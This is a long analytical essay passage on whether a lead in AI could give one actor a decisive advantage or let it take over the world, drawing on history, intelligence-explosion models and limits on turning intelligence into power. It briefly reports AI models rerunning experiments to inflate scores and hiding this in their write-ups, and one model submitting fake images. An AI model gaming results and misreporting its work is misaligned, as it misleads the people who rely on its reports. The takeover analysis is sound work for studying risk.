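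Kokotajlo also expects secrets to leak only slightly faster than they do today, since people and their institutions will not speed up as the technology does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. In his illustrative scenario, the leading AI project starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal only 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his 30-year standard only if change were at least 60 times faster.

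No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. Britain used laws to try to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Even while Britain's share of world output was rising, a few other powers stayed close enough to keep it in check. Kokotajlo replies that technology leaks far more from a whole economy than from an AI project. He also thinks rivals would find it harder to form a coalition to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

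His 30-year claim is least convincing for recent decades. The American armed forces of 2026 are much better equipped than any of 1996, but Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads in 1996 and could have answered an invasion by destroying American cities. The scaling also works only if everything speeds up together. A 30-year lead in 1939 included tanks, aircraft and trained crews as well as knowledge. If AI made research 100 times faster but factories only three times faster, a four-month lead would be mostly designs that nobody had built yet.

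### The American nuclear monopoly

Pimpale sees the early Cold War as a close analogue to being the first to have superintelligence. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, and for several years afterwards it had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and better means of delivering them.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bomb cores, while defeating the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 400 or so bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces also lacked the teams to assemble the few bombs they had. By January 1949 they had six assembly teams and more than 120 aircraft that could carry the weapons, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

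American planners doubted that even a large atomic attack would win a war. In 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, studied the effects of bombing 70 Soviet cities. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, reports that the committee concluded the bombs would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the war plan the chiefs approved that December. The chiefs expected to lose most of Western Europe at first, then win it back from Britain and North Africa in campaigns like those of 1944–45. Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same kind of war.

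One reader of Grace's guide suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year of its nuclear monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42. The planners' estimates support the second reader.

Some Americans nevertheless wanted a preventive war, one started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Gentile explains that they believed no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy an enemy's air force before it could take off. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy building a force to destroy America had already committed an act of war. In December 1947 the official board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini made a similar case for striking first. The Joint Chiefs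 forwarded its report to President Truman with brackets around the relevant paragraphs.

In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon after, Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

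By then the monopoly was over, but American superiority was still growing. In April 1950 officials had drafted NSC-68, a strategy paper that called for enough military power to push the Soviet Union back without fighting. In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) points out that the government never carried out this policy. The build-up took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of 1954. Trachtenberg had earlier called the American nuclear advantage of these years a "wasting asset" because it would lose its value as Soviet forces grew.

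The weapons were also becoming far more destructive. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb over 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb it had dropped on Hiroshima, as Holloway notes. That March, the heads of the army and the navy warned that using the country's full nuclear power might leave such chaos in the Soviet Union that they could not see how the United States would cope with victory or run an occupation. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954), Eisenhower responded by refusing to accept any limits on how hard to hit the enemy once a war had begun, but spoke of fighting one only in retaliation for a heavy Soviet atomic attack. He doubted that nations would still exist in their present form afterwards, and believed that every free country that fought would end up a dictatorship.

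President Eisenhower told a press conference in August 1954 that preventive war was "an impossibility today", because it would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead, injured and mangled (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). He added that there were moral and political objections. Pimpale quotes a blunter remark: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Eisenhower had been less certain in September 1953, when he wrote privately to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race became unbearable, duty to future generations might require America to start a war at the best moment.

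VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006) argues that history has completely vindicated restraint, because the Soviet Union was always much weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed on its own. But the leaders of 1954 could not have known this. They expected a powerful rival to grow stronger, and still rejected preventive war because winning looked almost as bad as losing.

### What chosen cases can show

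A single success is enough to show that something is possible. The conquest of Mexico shows that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined, provided that it can recruit allies and keep them long enough. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons but did not come to rule the world, so having a revolutionary weapon first does not guarantee world rule.

Four cases cannot show how often a given lead would be enough, especially when writers choose them for their striking outcomes. A fair count would include Narváez's failed expedition to Florida. It would also include Japan, which American steamships forced to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan copied Western industry and weapons, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in war. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that policymakers want direct lessons from the past, while good historians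 stress uncertainty, context and what does not generalise.

The Aztecs could not attack Spain, so the Spanish king would have lost very little if Cortés had failed. A country that tried to conquer the world now would have its own cities within range of its rivals' missiles. Only the American case involves nuclear weapons, and the people who made that decision cared about the deaths a war would cause and about what would be left of their own country. One of Grace's readers thought that the United States would have refused even a 50% chance of ruling the world if losing meant its own destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept those odds.

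## How a lead in AI could grow or disappear

The United States kept its nuclear monopoly for only four years, and its bombs could not help anyone design better ones. AI can help design better AI, so a company a few months ahead of its rivals might use its best system to pull further ahead. But those rivals can train on the system's outputs, hire the people who built it or steal it.

### AI that improves AI

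Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the one before. AI research speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling.

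A simple model expresses this balance in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research (the running total of all research effort so far). If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, the model works as follows:

1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, which multiplies the running total by 2^(1/r).
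2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips do research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how doubling times change when r is above or below 1, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

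| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.8 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.4 months | 19.7 months |
| First ten doublings together | 26 months | 27 years |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. This is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. Forecasters often call its extreme form an intelligence explosion. In reality, progress would hit some limit first, because even perfect software needs some computing power to do anything useful. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

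A capability lead is how far one actor's AI is ahead of its rivals', measured in either time or performance. If two companies follow the same path six months apart, without exchanging ideas, the lead in time stays the same but the lead in performance can change. When the leader has doubled its software's efficiency once, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's. By the tenth doubling, it is about 29 times as efficient if r is 1.5, but only about 4% more efficient if r is 0.7.

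Nobody has measured r for AI systems that do all their own research, so estimates rely on what human researchers have achieved. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 1.2, the infinite series would take about 55 months instead of 29. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software and got a value below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition. Lowering r by a few tenths can turn an explosion into a slowdown, and the published range is far wider than that.

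### The shortage of computing power

Research also needs chips to run experiments. Suppose r is 1.5, but doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only 50% because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.59 ÷ 1.5, or 1.06, times as long as the last. A fairly mild bottleneck is therefore enough to stop the explosion. More efficient software might also ease the chip shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

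People who expect a fast acceleration reply that AI researchers could choose their experiments better, catch mistakes before an expensive run and learn more from small models. Sceptics answer that methods which work on small models often fail on large ones. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used about ten years of data from four AI companies to examine how easily companies can substitute research labour for computing power. They could do so easily in one version of the economists' model, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest models.

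The same disagreement appears in estimates of how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise its staff's productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had so far to double the speed of overall progress, or about 40-fold if the gain so far is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It offers a guess that researchers working five times faster would be enough, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. These are guesses and model outputs, but the gap between 5 and 40 matters because AI might reach the lower figure years before the higher one.

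### How much of the research AI does

In the model, AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had shared the work, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. To "lead" a task, the AI must do most of it from general instructions while people supervise.

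Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Claude was in effect grading itself, though Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to similar data. The 26% figure is the share of work that Claude led, and it does not measure how much faster the work goes.

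The work that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up a project. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. In June, human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

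Tests of whole research projects show what is still difficult for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, tried to match a training method that human researchers had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on the method or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips that run most AI) to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results.

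Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for its method slowing training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

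Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Since neither fully matched the original result, having the idea cannot be the only difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less clearly defined task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference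 submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their judgement was much worse. One agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and left more than half of their model budgets unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

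Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using seven leading models and 36 long tasks, describing current agents as "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". There is also evidence that AI can do useful work on its developer's own models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI claimed that this saved its researchers several weeks.

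Luna's training had known methods and measurable goals, and current agents are strongest at work of that kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, today's agents could already be speeding up progress considerably. Owen and Bye also point out that recent models do far better on such work than models from a year ago would have.

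Outsiders might not notice if one company began to pull ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Nearly all the evidence about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to publish.

### How rivals catch up

Publicly available models are close in capability, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight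 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. A company doing secret research would use its best internal model, while its competitors could study only the models on sale. However, the figures compare free models with the best paid ones, so the gap between the two strongest companies could be smaller.

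One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer skills that took the leader years of trial and error to develop, and the copier needs only the access an ordinary customer has. Distillation does not provide the chips to run the copier's model or the research skills to improve on the leader's.

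In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It is unclear how much distillation helped them. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

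Catching up can also be easier because the leader has already shown what works. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that computing power and data have diminishing returns. If so, the leader needs more of both for each further step, while its followers can still take the earlier steps that need less. The paper accepts that better algorithms could overcome this, but only if algorithmic progress does not also have diminishing returns. This is the same uncertainty that r describes.

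Stealing a model's weights could erase a lead at once. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model without repeating the training. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, of which only the highest would keep out a determined, well-funded state. Most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. A thief would still need people able to run and improve the model, though AI could increasingly help with that.

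Spies can also steal knowledge that would help a rival train its own model. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Staff legally take much of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. In 2025 Meta offered researchers at rival companies very large pay packages to join its new superintelligence laboratory. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

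### How far ahead is far enough

Even a lead that survives all this might not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* argues that no single step in AI capability need let its owner dominate everyone one step behind, though people who favour a race seem to imagine one that would. If successive levels of capability are numbered CL-1, CL-2 and so on, as in the paper, an AI at CL-30 might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over rivals at CL-15, but not over rivals at CL-29.

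The feedback model gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to get 15 levels ahead, if we treat each level as one doubling of software efficiency (the paper does not define its levels this way). With r = 1.5 and a follower six months behind, the leader gets 15 doublings ahead only after almost 22 doublings of its own, when its software is more than three million times as efficient as it was at the start. If software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching a limit, the lead would peak at about five doublings, and the follower would reach the same limit six months after the leader. Such a brief lead might still be decisive, but only if the leader could turn it into power before the follower caught up.

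Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead relied heavily on secrecy. In early 2021, he withdrew a central part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

He confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, so the company is three years ahead. If general progress then makes everyone ten times faster, the rivals can discover 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas.

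Kokotajlo compares two projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. Public discoveries are like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from this wind, the leader's advantage in seconds shrinks dramatically. The 29-fold advantage in the example with r = 1.5 therefore depends on the two companies working separately. If they mostly learned from the same published research, a high r would speed up both and leave a much smaller gap.

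Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible. He guesses that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. He still expects leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, but is no longer sure that this would preserve a lead.

Automating research could slow some kinds of diffusion, which is the spread of a technology from its leader to others by copying, trade, theft or independent discovery. Competitors could not hire away automated researchers, and fewer people would need to know how the best system worked. A company that kept this system for its own use would also prevent rivals from training their models on its outputs, though it would lose the income from selling access. But theft would become much more serious. A thief who took a company's research notes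 in 2020 needed skilled people to make sense of them, whereas one who took the weights of an automated researcher could use it to do the research, given enough chips to run it.

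## What limits the conversion of intelligence into power

A company that was years ahead in AI research would still own only software, chips and a large stock of designs. To use these to control people, it would have to build things, beat opponents, and get armies, ministries and firms to change how they work. Sceptics argue that intelligence helps much less with these jobs than with research, so an enormous advantage in intelligence might produce only a modest advantage in power.

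### Experiments and construction

In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days.

Amdahl's law, which also limits how much AI can speed up AI research, puts this in a formula. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors:

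speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on the part AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with eight years of thinking (s = 0.8) and two years of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the programme takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years. If the thinking becomes instant, s/k falls to zero and the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, but building and testing still take two years, however intelligent the designers are.

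| Share of the programme that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A fivefold speed-up would still produce a large lead if only one side had it. In six years the leader would make 30 years of ordinary progress while a rival without AI made six, which would put the leader 24 years ahead. That is a little short of the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo guessed would be enough to conquer the world. But if the rival's AI is just as fast and starts six months later, the leader is ahead by only two and a half years of ordinary progress.

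Better thinking can also shorten the building and testing, because an engineer who understands a design well needs fewer prototypes. The scientists of the Manhattan Project tested their complicated plutonium bomb, but they were so sure the simpler uranium bomb would work that they didn't test it before the attack on Hiroshima. Experiments can also run side by side. If better designs halve the two years of building and testing in the example, and parallel work halves them again, the programme takes six months and the speed-up is 20. Covid vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine partly because companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The previous fastest, for mumps, had taken about four years.

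Parallel tests need more equipment, though, and some experiments are hard to shorten. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival. Often the result of one test determines which test to do next. Although the uranium bomb needed no trial explosion, the Manhattan Project spent most of its money building and running the plants that made material for the bombs.

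An actor with very fast AI might avoid the delays of construction by choosing projects that need little of it. This is one reason hacking features in so many takeover scenarios. How much Amdahl's law protects the rest of the world therefore depends on whether an actor could take control almost entirely by thinking.

### Chaos and prediction

Some of those scenarios also assume an AI that can foresee how the world will react to everything it does. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023) that physics makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. These systems are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about their present state grow exponentially. Computer simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in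 the same place.

A simplified calculation shows why more intelligence helps so little in forecasting chaotic systems. If errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold, the forecast lasts ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend it to only 20 days, and a million times more precisely to 30. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement, and in some systems an uncertainty the size of an atom soon grows large enough to see. Heninger and Johnson say that such systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence". They accept that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people can, much as climate scientists can estimate next year's rainfall without knowing which days will be wet. In more complicated kinds of chaos, even the statistics change unpredictably.

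Heninger and Johnson suspect that human behaviour is partly unpredictable for the same reason. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether this affects what the whole brain does. If it does, a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond to a message, and would find it harder to control that person precisely for a long time.

Several readers replied that control does not require this kind of foresight. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but can keep it within reach of the flippers. We can also predict that a leading chess program will beat a beginner without predicting the beginner's moves. Another reader pointed out that chaotic systems can be unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push now makes a big difference later. In the 1980s, NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to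 send a spacecraft to a comet it had not been built to visit.

But steering needs repeated corrections. NASA's engineers could keep adjusting the spacecraft's course, and nobody was trying to push it back. According to a further comment, opponents who watch a system closely and respond quickly can cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan. They can also base their decisions on random numbers.

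Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on a long chain of exact human reactions, but much less of an obstacle to an actor that can watch what happens and adjust. We also can't infer much from chaos about how far AI could surpass people. One reader imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually able humans, working together at 100 times human speed and operating trillions of robots. That AI would not be omniscient, but it would hardly need omniscience to far surpass people.

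### Opponents who hide and adapt

Enemies, unlike the weather, try to mislead anyone forecasting what they will do. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random will break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Few real conflicts are so simple, but armies also vary the routes and times of their patrols to make them harder to predict.

Returns to intelligence can also diminish when both sides are already very good. The leading chess programs make so few mistakes that most games between them would end in a draw from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments often start games from unbalanced positions. Any of these programs would still beat the human world champion decisively. If war and politics resembled chess in this respect, a state with slightly better AI than its rival would gain little from the difference, while an AI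 system fighting people who had no comparable AI on their side could win easily.

A stronger player can win even when information is hidden and alliances shift. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about making and betraying alliances, and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. But both programs had learned from enormous numbers of games with fixed rules. An attacker cannot fight thousands of practice wars against a real enemy, and the enemy may have weapons that the attacker does not know about.

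The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that the task is very complex, that the attacker could not test the plan in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys and act at random. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. If she is right, rival governments will have better information about each other.

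A more intelligent attacker can also win by choosing a kind of contest in which its opponents have no experience, or by adapting faster than they do. If an AI revises its plan every few minutes and a government needs a week to respond, the government will always be responding to a plan that is a week out of date. The government could restore the balance by letting an AI make its decisions too, but only if that AI is about as good as the attacker's and stays loyal.

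### Organisations that change slowly

An organisation that owns a technology must also learn how to use it, and often has to restructure itself to do so. In May 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many of theirs had thicker armour. Germany had put its tanks into divisions with their own infantry and artillery, and had fitted nearly all the tanks with radios. It defeated France in six weeks.

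*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies this point to the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers how either country could turn it into wealth, power and influence. It mainly concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The system would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. An AI that could do everything a naval officer does might add little if the navy had to rebuild its ships to use it. In some cases, the report says, the conversion could prove unworkable.

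CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
- More influence over the information that people around the world receive.
- New military capabilities.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its owner's wishes.
- Political effects that follow from the other changes.

AGI could leave the country that built it weaker than before, either through loss of control or through its political effects. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society, because cohesion could otherwise deteriorate at home and abroad. Even if AGI gave a country better weapons, the country could therefore be less able to agree on how to use them.

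CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The leader's best opportunity to convert AGI into lasting power is in the third phase, while it alone has the technology. If the conversion takes five years and the rival catches up in one, most of the benefit arrives too late to be decisive. The phases may also blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually and outsiders might not be sure it had arrived. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if coming second would leave time to recover.

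Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the argument from two governments to society as a whole. They think advanced AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms the world. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also reject the opposite tendency to treat today's institutions as fixed and make technology fit around them.

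Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and their critics reply that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but would go on to ask whether regulators could safely make them faster, for instance by letting computer models replace some of the testing.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. One reason is that a system can look good in tests but fail in practice. A tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came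 from detecting what doctors had already noticed.

These arguments apply better to whole societies than to a single ambitious actor. A would-be ruler might need only one army or company to reorganise around AI, rather than every hospital and law firm to adopt it, and the slower everyone else is, the bigger the advantage of moving first. Germany, for example, did not have to wait for France to modernise. AI that can do whole jobs might also require less reorganisation than earlier technologies, because its owner could staff a new organisation with it instead of retraining an old one. Governments that feel threatened can also drop procedures they would otherwise follow for years.

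A new organisation staffed by AI still has to deal with existing ones. It buys parts from ordinary suppliers, needs permits and electricity, and may depend on soldiers or officials who do not trust it. An actor that wants to rule a country with a working economy, and not only defeat its army, has to get most of these people to cooperate or replace them.

### Work that a computer can check, and work that it can't

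Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could be superhuman at mathematics and still mediocre at strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

The best AI results on problems with verifiable answers are extraordinary. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that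 about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century without a break.

A result like this makes it hard to argue that AI cannot do original thinking at the highest level. In terms of Amdahl's law, k can be enormous for some kinds of thinking. But the proof does not shorten the time a programme spends on building and testing, which is 1 − s in the formula. It does not help with chaos either. Weather forecasters use versions of the same equations, and knowing that solutions can break down does not let them forecast any further ahead.

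Freelance work is a better test of how AI performs without an automatic check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most were real commissions that professionals had completed, and the typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, the Chinese technology site 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

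Fable 5 still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects, but the success rate had risen more than sixfold in about nine months. Only people can reliably judge this kind of work, so after such a rise it is hard to believe that AI will stay confined to problems with checkable answers. Some of the gain came from better organisation and more money. In the July test, a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. Judging the results remains hard for AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, they overrated the newer models' success by a factor of 2.5 to 3. One AI model had submitted fake images of a three-dimensional object, and an evaluator could detect the fakery only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the object's shape.

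AI models also fall short in tests of ordinary office work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on jobs that Epoch AI staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong later tested six models, including the newest from the makers of those two, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

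The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves dealing with other people, or whose quality takes time to judge. Building a coalition, running an intelligence service and governing a conquered country all involve both. No one in these tests tried to make the AI fail, either. Math problems don't adapt to the solver's approach, and a client who orders a floor plan wants it to be good. The gains of 2026 therefore give little reason to strengthen or weaken the arguments about hidden information and adaptive opponents. They slightly weaken the argument from slow adoption, because an AI that completes whole projects is easier to adopt than one that needs constant help.

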